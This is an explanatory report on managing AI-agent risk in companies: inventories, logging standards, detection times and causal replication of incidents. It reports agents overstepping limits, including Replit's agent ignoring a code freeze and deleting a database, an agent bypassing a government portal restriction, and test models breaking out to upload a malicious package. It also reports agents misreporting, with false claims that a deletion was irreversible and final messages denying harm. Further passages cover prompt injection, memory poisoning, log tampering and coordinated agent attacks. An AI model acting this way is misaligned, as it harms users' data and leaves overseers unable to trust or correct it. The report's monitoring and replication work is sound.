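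Some agents cannot appear on either list, which makes the estimate too low. For example, a script that reads local files and uses a model on the same laptop needs no access grant and sends nothing to a provider. The estimate can also be too high, because the lists overlap less if cloud agents appear only in the grants and laptop scripts appear only in the traffic.

The example company could check its estimate by scanning employees' machines. The 110 agents it has already seen should include about 92% of those the scan finds if it has 120 agents in total, and about 69% if it has 160. The company keeps 120 as its working figure but considers it more likely to be too low than too high.

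The calculation also assumes that the set of agents did not change between searches, which is doubtful if agents create other tools. Canale and Soulis model this with illustrative numbers. In one example, existing unapproved tools generate new ones equal to 10% of their total each month, and each employee who uses an agent adds half a tool a month. If the company retires 5% of the tools each month, the total grows without limit. If it retires 15%, the total levels off at 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 tools per employee who uses an agent. Nobody has measured how fast such tools generate new ones, so the model is not a forecast, but it is a reason to repeat the search regularly.

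### What to record for each agent

The table shows the entry for the agent that deleted the example company's customer records.

| Field | What to record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named person who answers for the agent | Head of customer data |
| Purpose | The task, and when someone will review the need for it | Delete duplicate customer records nightly; review every six months |
| Permissions | What it can read, change or delete, and with which credential | Read and delete customer records, through its own service account |
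| Data reached | Everything the credential opens, even if the task does not need it | Client firms' contact details and orders |
| Reversibility | How to undo each kind of action, and when somebody last tested this | Restore from backup the same day; worked after the recent deletions |

Ownership needs to be checked whenever somebody changes jobs or leaves, and it is often unclear from the start. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) describes a Splunk survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff, in which 38% said their organization had not clearly defined who was accountable for monitoring AI. Purpose matters because a reviewer can't judge an agent's permissions without knowing its task. A reviewer who knew that the finance agent needed invoices could have asked why it was still reading approval notes.

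Reversibility should have its own field because two agents with the same permissions can cause very different losses. A company can restore a deleted record if it has a separate backup, but it cannot recall a leaked file. The backup also needs to be recent and restorable. The newest one Crane could restore was three months old. In Rubrik's survey, 88% of respondents said they could not roll back agents' actions without disrupting their systems.

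A company has to collect the information for these fields from its own systems, because public cases don't provide it. Kumar and colleagues list the affected agent's access to tools as unknown in all 487 of their records, and they found too little information on reversibility to analyse it.

Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio argues in Help Net Security that a company can start securing its agents before it has a complete inventory of them. He would start with the agent that can reach the company's most critical data, and restrict it to the few actions it needs. But a company can't calculate an incident rate from its most dangerous agents alone.

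## Recording and detecting what an agent did

An inventory shows which agents a company runs and what they can access. After an incident, investigators also need to know what an agent did, and they can't recreate most of that information later. A company's usual logs of logins, database changes and network traffic may show which records an account deleted, but not why an agent chose them.

### Why ordinary security logs miss agent incidents

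Security monitoring mostly looks for signs of an intruder, such as repeated failed logins, unfamiliar devices or refused requests. A harmful agent session may contain none of these, because the agent uses valid credentials and has permission for every call it makes.

The log may also name the wrong party, so an employee's name and email address in it don't prove that the employee did anything. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes agents that log in and act with an employee's permissions, which puts the employee's name in the log. Agents that share a service account are hard to tell apart (Goli, 2026, *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*). Anthropic, a model provider, labels each event in its audit feed with an actor, but processes that it runs on a user's behalf can appear there as the user.

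Often the harm lies in the sequence of actions. An agent might read a customer list, save it as a file and email the file to an outside address. A company could have good reasons to permit each step but not all three in a row. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that was researching government spending on medicines when an Australian government portal restricted its access. The agent found a way around the restriction and opened non-public files. A log that records each request separately would show a refusal and a later success, with nothing to connect them. Many agent incidents involve no failed request. When a request does fail, conventional logs can identify it but often not the earlier event that caused it, according to *AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution* (Pei, 2026).

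The text that redirected an agent may also be gone before anyone looks for it. An attacker can plant instructions on a web page and remove them hours later. The network log would still contain the page's address, but not the words the agent read. The agent's context, meaning all the text available to the model at a given step, may also be lost when the session ends. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore recommend storing the full context in a form that nobody can alter.

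When an agent operates a web browser, a log may record where it clicked on a page without showing what the click did, such as approving a payment. Pustozerova and colleagues call this difficulty the semantic gap.

### What to keep

Two proposals set out what a company should record. Ezell and colleagues started from the possible causes of an incident, borrowing from the way aviation and other safety-critical industries investigate accidents. They sort causes into three groups:

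- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include its training, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its scaffolding.
- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a web page with planted instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

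Ezell and colleagues illustrate the cognitive errors with a coding assistant that adds payments to a website. It might overlook existing code or fail to understand that subscriptions need repeated billing. It might also build its own card form instead of using a safer ready-made one, or leave out error handling. Any of these mistakes could produce a broken payment page, but they have different remedies.

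User prompts and outside material can reveal contextual factors, and scaffolding logs can reveal system factors. The model's reasoning, responses and actions can help identify all three groups of factors. Public information about EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, shows that the assistant's filters could miss the malicious email, but not whether the model mistook the hidden commands for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to determine which happened.

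Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts and focused on attacks. They added records of the agent's memory, because an attacker can plant something in one session that takes effect in another. They also want records of the identity behind every tool call and the chain of delegation, which shows who started a task and which agents passed it on. Autonomy needs two entries, one for the level the designers intended and one for the level the agent actually had. For example, a company may require approval for deletions, while an employee has set the agent to run without asking.

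They would also keep all messages between agents. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, investigated the attack on Hugging Face and found, according to Goli, that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack. Anyone with only one agent's log would have missed most of the coordination.

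The table combines the two proposals. The last row comes from Goli, who wants a policy system separate from the model to make and record each decision to allow an action.

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| User's request and system prompt | What did people ask the agent to do? |
| Outside material the agent read, with its source and version | Did planted or wrong information influence it? |
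| Model's reasoning | What plan did the model produce before it acted? |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | What did the agent do, and what came back? |
| Scaffolding logs | Did a filter or other ordinary software fail? |
| Versions and settings of the model, agent and tools | Had anything changed, and can the team rerun the session? |
| Memory reads and writes | Did an earlier session affect this one? |
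| Identity and credential for each tool call | Whose permissions did the agent use? |
| Delegation chain | Who started the task, and who passed it on? |
| Designed and actual autonomy | Should a person have approved the action, and did anyone? |
| Messages between agents | Did the instruction or error come from another agent? |
| Authorization decision and policy version | Why did the system allow the action? |

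The credential entry should identify the token without containing it, because otherwise anyone who can read the log could use it. The whole list is based on expert judgement. Pustozerova and colleagues call their scheme preliminary and leave open which fields should be mandatory.

Few companies will need every field for every agent. Goli would ask less of an agent that summarises public documents than of one that can move money or change records. The example company keeps full traces for the 10,000 sessions a year in which its agents can change or delete data.

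### A trace from the example company

The example company's agent wrongly deleted 400 customer records on one night and 250 on the next. This is the trace of the first night, beside what the company's ordinary logs show. Without the two entries in bold, the session would look like normal work.

| Time | Trace | Ordinary logs |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | A schedule starts the agent, which the head of customer data owns | Service account logs in |
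| 02:00:02 | Task: delete duplicate customer records; no approval needed for each deletion | Nothing |
| 02:00:05 | Tool call: read 402 records | Service account reads 402 records |
| 02:00:06 | **Result: the email field is blank in all 402 records** | Nothing |
| 02:00:12 | **Reasoning: there are no email addresses to compare, so records with the same phone number count as duplicates** | Nothing |
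| 02:00:17 | Tool call: delete 400 records, listed by number | Service account deletes 400 records |
| 02:00:19 | Result: 400 records deleted, no errors | Nothing |
| 02:00:20 | Session ends; the agent wrote nothing to memory | Service account logs out |

The agent deletes 200 to 500 records on most nights, so deleting 400 would not stand out. The 402 records involved belonged to staff at two client firms, and everyone at each firm shared a switchboard number. The agent kept one record per firm and deleted the rest.

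Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its action, so the team has to check the reasoning entry. Here the list of deleted records supports the entry, since exactly one record remains for each phone number.

The empty memory entry is also useful. If the agent had saved its phone-number rule, it might have kept using it even after the email addresses came back. Because it saved nothing, the team should check whether the email field was still blank on the second night. This inference works only if the company was logging memory writes.

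An attack could have produced the same ordinary logs. If somebody had typed an instruction into the notes of one customer record telling the agent to match on phone numbers, the service account would still have read 402 records and deleted 400. To rule this out, the team needs the full text of the records the agent read. The trace also doesn't show why the email field was blank, so the team would have to run controlled tests to find out.

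### What current log standards cover

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the records software produces about its own operation. It divides a trace into spans, each describing one step, such as a model request or a tool call. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* set out the fields for generative AI.

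| Record | Treatment in OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|
| Agent's name, ID and version | Included when available |
| Conversation ID and model name | Included when available |
| Tool's name and type, and an ID for each call | Recommended |
| Tool arguments and results | Only if the company opts in |
| Instructions, prompts and model outputs | Only if the company opts in |
| Retrieved documents and search text | Only if the company opts in |
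| Who authorized the task, approvals, policy decisions, delegation | No field |

With the default settings, the example company would not record either of the entries in bold. It would know that the agent called a deletion tool, but not which records the agent asked the tool to delete. OpenTelemetry leaves this content out because it is often large and sensitive. For live systems where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace.

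In a commentary on the missing fields in the last row, TinyFish argues that the conventions suit a developer looking for a bug better than an auditor asking who approved an action. A company can add its own fields for approvals, but other companies' software won't automatically recognize them.

The conventions are also still changing, so two products that support OpenTelemetry can record different things. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and version 1.39 added records for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. In May 2026 both sets of conventions still had "Development" status, and TrueFoundry reports the same status after they moved to a separate repository. Software built for version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep producing its old format unless someone changes a setting.

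Someone also has to connect each agent framework to the conventions and maintain the connection. *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (OpenTelemetry, 2026) says this takes substantial engineering time for every framework. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the result.

Security teams usually collect logs from many systems in one monitoring product, which needs a shared event format such as the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF). The version of OCSF that lmodel publishes can add AI details, such as the model's name and the amount of text it processed, to events about databases, running programs and requests between systems. OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* maps an agent's tool use onto an existing OCSF event type so that current monitoring products can read it. Microsoft,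 which calls the area an "evolving space", has a format for agent events in its Sentinel product, and Google Cloud has separate labels for models, agents and tools. These formats make it easier to search for one agent's activity across systems, if those systems record it.

Model providers also keep logs, but what they cover varies by product. Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API* describes an audit feed for its developer platform that records logins and changes to settings, but not what users or models did in a conversation. The feed only records events after a customer enables it, so enabling it after an incident won't recover records of that incident.

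Fuller records exist for some agent products. In *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, Anthropic announced session transcripts that include prompts, responses, tool calls, timestamps and a verified user ID. The beta excluded Claude Code on the web and sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. According to Anthropic's documentation, a company with only a standalone developer account gets the audit feed but no transcripts.

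Anthropic also began exporting traces in OpenTelemetry's format on 14 October 2026, as a beta. Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026) explains that the default setting exports only metadata and that traces can be collected in two ways. Tracing in the customer's own code misses tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, while tracing on Anthropic's side misses tools that run in the customer's code. If an agent read a planted instruction through web search and then deleted records with the company's own tool, each method would record only one of those two steps. A customer can turn on both methods to see the steps in one trace.

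### Limits on keeping and trusting logs

Storage costs depend heavily on what a company keeps. Suppose each of the example company's 10,000 sessions has 50 steps, and each step sends the model 400 kilobytes of text. One session then produces 20 megabytes, and a year's sessions produce 200 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop. Much of that text is repeated, because each step usually resends the earlier conversation. The cost could still be considerable if a monitoring service charges for every gigabyte it receives, or if the company also records read-only sessions and screenshots.

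Personal data is probably the harder problem. A full trace can contain customers' details, employees' messages and confidential documents. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to hold no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose. Pogorelec reports a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, in which 46% named privacy, legal and compliance limits as a barrier to detecting insider incidents, the most common answer. Thieves can also target the logs. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) mentions criminals' claims that attackers may capture prompts and AI-generated data along with whatever else they steal.

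Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs investigation. Reports to outsiders could use redacted extracts from these logs. They also suggest keeping logs longer for agents that handle money or do other work in which an incident could be severe. A company shouldn't rely on its model provider to keep a copy. They report that in 2025 Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it.

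The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs throughout their lifetime, and the logs must be retained for at least six months, as Pustozerova and colleagues explain. These requirements have been delayed and start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. An agent that deletes duplicate customer records would probably not count as high-risk. The rules also don't name fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, so a company could keep logs for six months and still lack the evidence it needs.

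Six months may also be too short. If an attacker plants a false instruction in an agent's memory in January and the agent acts on it in August, a company that keeps logs for the minimum period will already have deleted the record of how the instruction got there. One compromise is to delete the full text of most sessions early but keep memory writes, their sources and the list of tool calls for longer.

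Logs can also be wrong because a person or an agent has changed them. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide what it did, and that an attacker who knows what a company records may design an attack that leaves no trace in the logs. The agent's credentials should therefore not allow it to edit its own log. A company can also give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated partly from the previous entry, so that the fingerprints no longer match if an entry is later changed. This can reveal changed entries, but not actions the system never recorded.

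Clocks on different systems often differ, which can put events in the wrong order. In the example company's trace, the agent chose its phone-number rule at 02:00:12 and deleted the records at 02:00:17. If the database's clock ran ten seconds slow, its log would show the deletion at 02:00:07, before the decision that led to it. An investigator could wrongly conclude that the agent had made up its reasoning afterwards. Matching entries by the ID of the tool call is safer, but it works only if the tool passes that ID to the database.

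### How long detection takes

Published figures on detection times are scarce, and they measure different things. The UK's AI Security Institute contained one incident within an hour, according to Goli. During a test of its hacking ability, one of the institute's agents had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Monitoring picked up unusual data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Because it was testing for hacking, the institute had more reason to watch closely than most companies do.

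Other cases took much longer, although the dates don't show when anyone first noticed a problem. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the source four days later, on 20 July. The OpenAI agent got into the Australian portal on 18 June, but Services Australia, the affected agency, received no notice until 10 September, 84 days later.

The only average detection time comes from the Trellix survey, whose respondents said they took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. AI and other autonomous systems accounted for an average of 28% of those incidents, so most did not involve agents. The times are also estimates, and they exclude incidents that nobody found. In the same survey, 79% said AI made insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate.

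The example company's agent began deleting the wrong records at 02:00 on the first night, and staff noticed 31 hours later, at about 09:00 on the morning after the second night. Noticing after seven hours would still have given them time to stop the agent before it deleted the other 250 records. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, so faster detection could have shortened the outage but not prevented the deletion.

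An alert for unusually large deletions would have missed the example company's incident, because 400 was a normal number to delete. An alert for blank email fields would have caught it, but only if the monitoring system had access to tool results, which OpenTelemetry's conventions omit by default. Sophos recommends treating prompts as security logs, and memory writes and handoffs between agents as security events. It also warns that endpoint monitoring often does not cover containers, short-lived virtual machines and developers' own computers, where agents may run.

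Judging whole sessions produces fewer false alarms than judging each step at the same error rate, which saves the team a lot of work. Suppose one of the example company's 10,000 sessions a year is harmful, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The team would get about 100 false alarms a year, or two a week, which it could probably review. If the detector judged each of a session's 50 steps separately, it would produce about 5,000 false alarms a year, or 14 a day. Judging whole sessions also suits incidents in which no single step looks wrong.

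### When an outside attacker uses AI

Better logging of a company's own agents does little to show whether an intruder used an agent of their own. The intruder's model usually runs on the intruder's computer or a provider's servers, so the victim never sees its prompts or reasoning. The victim's logs contain logins, commands and files, which look much the same whether a person or an agent produced them.

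Sophos learned how one attacker used AI only because the attacker had left the tools on a device in a customer's network that Sophos could examine. About a dozen agents were writing malware there and testing it against security products. They produced nearly 80 modules and tried more than 70 ways to avoid detection. The agents reported almost complete success in their notes, but Sophos found that the evidence didn't fully support this. The attacker later deployed ransomware and stole data, but Sophos saw no sign of AI inside the finished malware. A company hit by that malware would have had no direct evidence that agents helped build it.

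Sophos describes LameHug, malware that gets commands from an online model while running on the victim's computer. Its traffic to the AI service is one of the few reliable ways to detect it, although a company whose staff use the same service would first have to know which connections to expect. The model provider may also have evidence that the victim lacks. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored attackers had used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets.

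Sophos concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security vendor can prove. That is plausible given how little evidence reaches victims, but victims' logs can't show how many attacks go unproven. After a break-in, the example company should enter "unknown" on its coding sheet under whose agent was involved, unless the attacker's files or a provider's records settle the question.

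## Establishing the cause of an incident

The example company's trace shows that, before the first wrongful deletion, its agent found the email field blank and matched customers by phone number instead. It doesn't show which of these facts the company should treat as the cause. If the agent used phone numbers only because the field was blank, someone has to find out why it was blank. If the agent would have used phone numbers anyway, filling in the field wouldn't have prevented the deletion, and the company has to change the agent's instructions or its permission to delete.

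The cause also determines the risk category, and therefore what the team must count to estimate how often such incidents will happen. Damage from faulty data depends on how often the data is faulty, while hijackings depend on how many attackers can place text where the agent will read it. A company that confuses the two may buy the wrong control. For example, a filter for planted instructions would not have stopped this deletion, because nobody had planted any.

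### First reports and their errors

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to collect 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. The agents then compared each record with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own account or a security advisory. They confirmed 168 records as written and 76 after a correction. Another two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed.

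Most corrections concerned a number, a date or a model name, so 30% is not the share of reports that name the wrong cause. The agents that wrote the records may also have introduced some of the errors. The conflicts were more serious. According to a headline in one case, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

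Later accounts often repeat early mistakes, as some did with PocketOS. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) still refers to "permanent data loss", although the victim recovered the data.

Sources sometimes roughly agree on the facts of an incident but not on its cause. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) attributes an outage of about 13 hours at Amazon Web Services to a coding agent that deleted and recreated part of a live environment. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, according to press coverage that Wang and colleagues cite. Both explanations could be true, since an agent can make a bad decision that better access controls would have blocked.

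Asking the agent what happened doesn't resolve such disputes. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the final message from agents running Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

### Turning a report into an experiment

ROGUE-AI, a system by Wang and colleagues, treats an incident report as a causal claim with five parts. The parts are shown here for the July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database.

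| Part of the claim | Meaning | Replit example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the user asked for | Fix a bug in a demo application |
| Environment | The systems and rules around the agent | A code repository during a freeze on changes |
| Hazard | The part of the environment that the report blames | Tests that use the production database |
| Action | What the agent did | Run the tests |
| Harm | The result | Loss of production records |

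AI agents rebuild the incident offline with invented data. They also build a matched control, a copy that lacks only the hazard. Models then attempt the same task several times in each version. The effect of the hazard on a given model is the difference between two harm rates:

effect = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

The experimenters set the hazard themselves, so the difference in harm between hazard and control sessions can't come from some other feature that tends to accompany the hazard in real companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with a hazard (17.9%) and in one of 549 control sessions (0.2%), an effect of 17.7 percentage points. Without the control, a model that deletes data carelessly with or without the hazard would seem to confirm every report about a deletion.

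The comparison is useful only if the two versions meet five conditions.

| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| An agent can reach the hazard | Otherwise no model could fail, however reckless |
| Harm is impossible without the hazard | Otherwise harm in the control has another source |
| The versions differ only in the hazard | Otherwise the effect could come from a second change |
| Ordinary work on the task leads to the hazard | Otherwise the experiment tests an unnatural situation |
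| Every detail comes from the report or its sources, or is a neutral default | Otherwise the experiment tests a different claim |

If the first three conditions hold, the difference is a fair estimate of the hazard's effect in the rebuilt environment. The last two determine whether the result applies to the original incident. A scripted policy that acts recklessly must cause harm in the hazard version and none in the control. A model from a different vendor reviews each build, and ordinary code checks the files, database rows or payments left at the end to determine whether harm occurred.

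Despite these checks, in seven replications that reproduced harm, the control differed from the hazard version in ways other than the hazard, so part of the measured effect may come from those other differences.

### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's agent. According to SaaStr's account, he had written eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes. The agent made changes anyway and deleted the production database. It then claimed that the deletion could not be undone, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered databases. Lemkin recovered the data. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was a demo containing real data, and he lost about 100 hours of work.

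At least two things could count as the cause: the agent ignored an instruction, and Replit used one database for preview, testing and production. Wang and colleagues tested the shared database hazard by rebuilding the incident. In their version, a user reports a broken search function during a code freeze. All versions of the app share one database, which is documented in the project's notes. The test setup recreates a table in that database, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database instead.

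Agents running five current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The shared database therefore made a large difference, but the experiment can't show how much the ignored freeze instruction mattered, because it applied in both versions.

The figure of about half is an average over models that behaved very differently. GPT-5.6-luna caused no loss in 66 sessions. Wang and colleagues also ran the same test three times each in two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, and both asked for permission instead of making the change.

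The rebuild also differs from what is known about the original incident. Heise reports that in Lemkin's screenshots, the agent said it had run a database command called "db:push" because the database appeared empty. In the rebuild, a routine test causes the loss. A shared database makes both mistakes possible, but deliberately changing a database is a different decision from running tests without noticing which database they write to. Replit's session log could show which happened, but Wang and colleagues had no access to it. Their experiment shows that a shared database can cause this kind of loss, but it does not establish what happened in Lemkin's session.

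Replit's main fix was to separate the databases. According to Replit's documentation, a published app now uses the production database, while the project editor keeps using the development one. The matched control makes nearly the same change, so it also tests the fix. Fortune reports that Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not alter code. SaaStr welcomed the mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

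### Results from 108 replications

Wang and colleagues found 199 incidents that they could study without training a model and in which the agent chose an action that caused the harm or achieved an attacker's goal. They built 108 replications of 96 of these incidents. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek attempted each version three times. Each model caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions.

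Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications. That figure includes older models and revised experiments.

| Result | Replications |
|---|---|
| At least one of the five current models caused harm | 57 |
| None of the five did, but an older or weaker model did | 23 |
| A model caused harm only after a revision to the replication | 16 |
| No model caused harm | 12 |

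The first three rows total 96 of 108 (89%). Current models account for 57 of the 108 (53%) in the main runs. Of these, 32 showed a difference too large to attribute to chance, 23 showed a weaker difference and two had no finished control. The revisions gave agents more turns or restored details that the report had left out, such as an interface that loads images automatically and so sends data to an attacker. Controls received the same revisions. The 89% is good evidence that most of the reported mistakes are possible, but it is not an estimate of the share that a current agent would repeat.

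A failed replication doesn't prove a report false. Several reports gave the destructive command but little of the session before it, so the builders had to guess what led to it. A small sample can also miss the failure. A model that causes no harm in 15 sessions could still cause harm in as many as about 20% of sessions overall.

The harm rates apply only to sessions that already contain a hazard, so a forecast also has to account for how rarely hazards occur. Applying 18% to all 10,000 of the example company's sessions would give 1,800 harmful sessions a year, which is too high.

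Averages also hide large differences between incidents. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2%. GPT-5.6-luna ran a cleanup script that reached the user's home directory in all 30 repeated sessions, but it never repeated the Replit deletion. A company will probably learn more from testing the hazards in its own systems than from comparing models' average scores. Prompt injection is an exception because the choice of model mattered more. In replications where the agent followed untrusted text, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 28% of sessions.

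The result for any single incident is less certain than the overall rate. To check how much the results depended on the builder, Wang and colleagues had another model rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the original reconstructions. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 11 of 30 sessions in the new versions and 11 of 33 in the old ones, but only six of the 11 incidents had the same result, repeated or not, in both versions.

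### Why most studied cases of real harm had no attacker

Of the 199 eligible incidents, 72 caused harm in real use. Of those 72, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. Researchers also demonstrated 89 attacks on commercial products, and 76 of these were prompt injections. A company that sets its priorities from published demonstrations alone would therefore prepare mainly for prompt injections, even though most of the incidents that caused harm had no attacker.

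The most common causes of real harm were acting on the wrong target, such as a production database, and taking a major step without a check that people would normally require. One assistant was told only to suggest which emails to delete, but it lost that instruction when it shortened its stored conversation to save space, and it deleted more than 200 emails. A defence that searches for malicious instructions would not catch such a case, because there are none.

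The labels are fairly reliable on whether an incident involved an attacker. When a model labelled the 72 incidents again without seeing the original labels, its labels matched the original ones on this question in 66 cases and on the cause in 55. This is one reason to trust the finding about attackers more than the ranking of causes. When a report gives several causes, Wang and colleagues record only the one closest to the agent's decision, but a company that wants to fix a problem should list them all.

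How the incidents were selected matters more than how they were labelled. The study excludes cases in which a malicious owner directed the agent, while the Agent Incident Registry includes them. This difference probably explains part of the gap between the study, where 86% of incidents had no adversary, and the registry, where the figure was only 42% of harmful events in which a generative AI agent acted. The study also relies on public reports, and a deleted database is easier to notice than a quiet theft of data, so the 86% may overstate the share of all incidents that had no adversary.

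Halamish and Tokarev, of the data security company Cyera, searched 7,246 public records and found 188 cases in which an agent caused direct harm without an outside attacker. This confirms that such incidents are common enough to matter. Their share of all agent incidents can't be estimated from these figures, because the researchers were looking specifically for damage that agents had caused unintentionally.

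### Warnings that name the hazard

Wang and colleagues next tested why agents took the harmful step. For each model, they chose 7 to 11 replications in which it had failed at least two of three attempts. They added a short note after each tool output and varied only the note's content. In the Replit rebuild, the full warning was that the tests delete the production database.

| Change | Sessions with harm, by model |
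|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note of the same length as the full warning | 83% to 98% |
| Note that states the hazard only | 58% to 82% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2% to 62% |
| Rule repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |

The neutral note shows that an interruption alone would not have helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 benefited most from the full warning, with which it caused harm in one of 40 sessions. The models seem to have needed help connecting a fact to its consequence. A judge model examined 164 harmful sessions and found none in which the agent had named the hazard in its text before acting, although an earlier tool output had shown the hazard in 64 of them.

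Wang and colleagues returned to the first harmful step in 208 sessions, changed the text in one way at a time, and had the same model choose again. In 118 sessions, at least one change removed the harm. In another 42, the model usually took the harmful step even with a warning immediately before it, and 37 of those 42 sessions used DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Someone also has to know about a hazard before they can warn an agent about it. Replit could have warned its agent that Lemkin's preview and live apps shared a database, but Lemkin didn't know this. Separating the databases protects users even when neither they nor the agent recognise the danger.

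### What a company can learn from its own traces

A full trace shows a company what its agent had read, so the company can restart the model from a step in the real session, change one piece of text and see whether the model acts differently. Anthropic did this after its models broke into outside systems during hacking tests. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration the models could reach the internet.

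Having an incident's logs is not enough to establish its cause, as Anthropic's first diagnosis shows. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) called the events closer to an operational failure than a case of misaligned models. This diagnosis relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which described the internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed strong evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims from the models' statements alone.

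After Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, Anthropic restarted the model from just before it committed to that plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, with or without the added evidence, so hints about the true situation would have been a weak fix. When a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

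In July Anthropic had noted that its most recent model stopped an attack once it identified its target as real. In the experiments, Anthropic reran that session from earlier points, and the model continued the attack in most runs. A trace records only one of the ways a session could have gone, so a good outcome may have been due to chance.

Anthropic could also search for similar cases because it had access to all its traces. Its first review covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Outsiders can't do this unless a company gives them access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices on the Hugging Face intrusion. METR's *Documented AI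 Agent Incidents* warns that incidents known only from public documents are often hard to judge because information is sparse.

Restarting a session also has weaknesses. In Anthropic's longer reruns, another model invented the tools' replies. The earlier steps also remain in the text, which can encourage the model to carry on. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An ordinary company also needs continued access to the same model version, and it usually can't inspect a model's internal workings as Anthropic did.

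The example company can still run a simple version of the experiment. It restores the 402 customer records to an isolated copy of the database and runs the agent 20 times under each of three conditions. These results are invented.

| Condition | Sessions that deleted real customers |
|---|---|
| Email field blank, as on the first night | 14 of 20 |
| Email addresses present | 0 of 20 |
| Email field blank, with a warning that customers may share a phone number and that deletion would remove real people | 3 of 20 |

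The blank field raises the harm rate from 0% to 70%. With only 20 sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the 70% rate is about 48% to 85%, but the difference from the control is far too large to be due to chance. The team can treat the blank field as a cause, though it still has to explain why the field was blank.

The team reads the same records through the agent's service account and through an administrator's account, and only the agent's account shows blanks. In the settings log, the team finds that a colleague had restricted access to email addresses the day before the first deletion. The database then returned empty fields instead of an error. The team restores the agent's access. It also makes the job stop whenever a required field is blank, because the agent still deleted real customers in three of the 20 sessions with a warning.

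## Counting incidents from public registers and legal reports

The example company has explained only one incident, which is too few to estimate a rate from. To learn from other companies, its security team can search public registers, whose editors compile incidents from published accounts, and look for reports that companies must file by law. The registers miss incidents that nobody has written about publicly, and most legal reports go to a regulator that may never release them.

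### Registers that cover all kinds of AI

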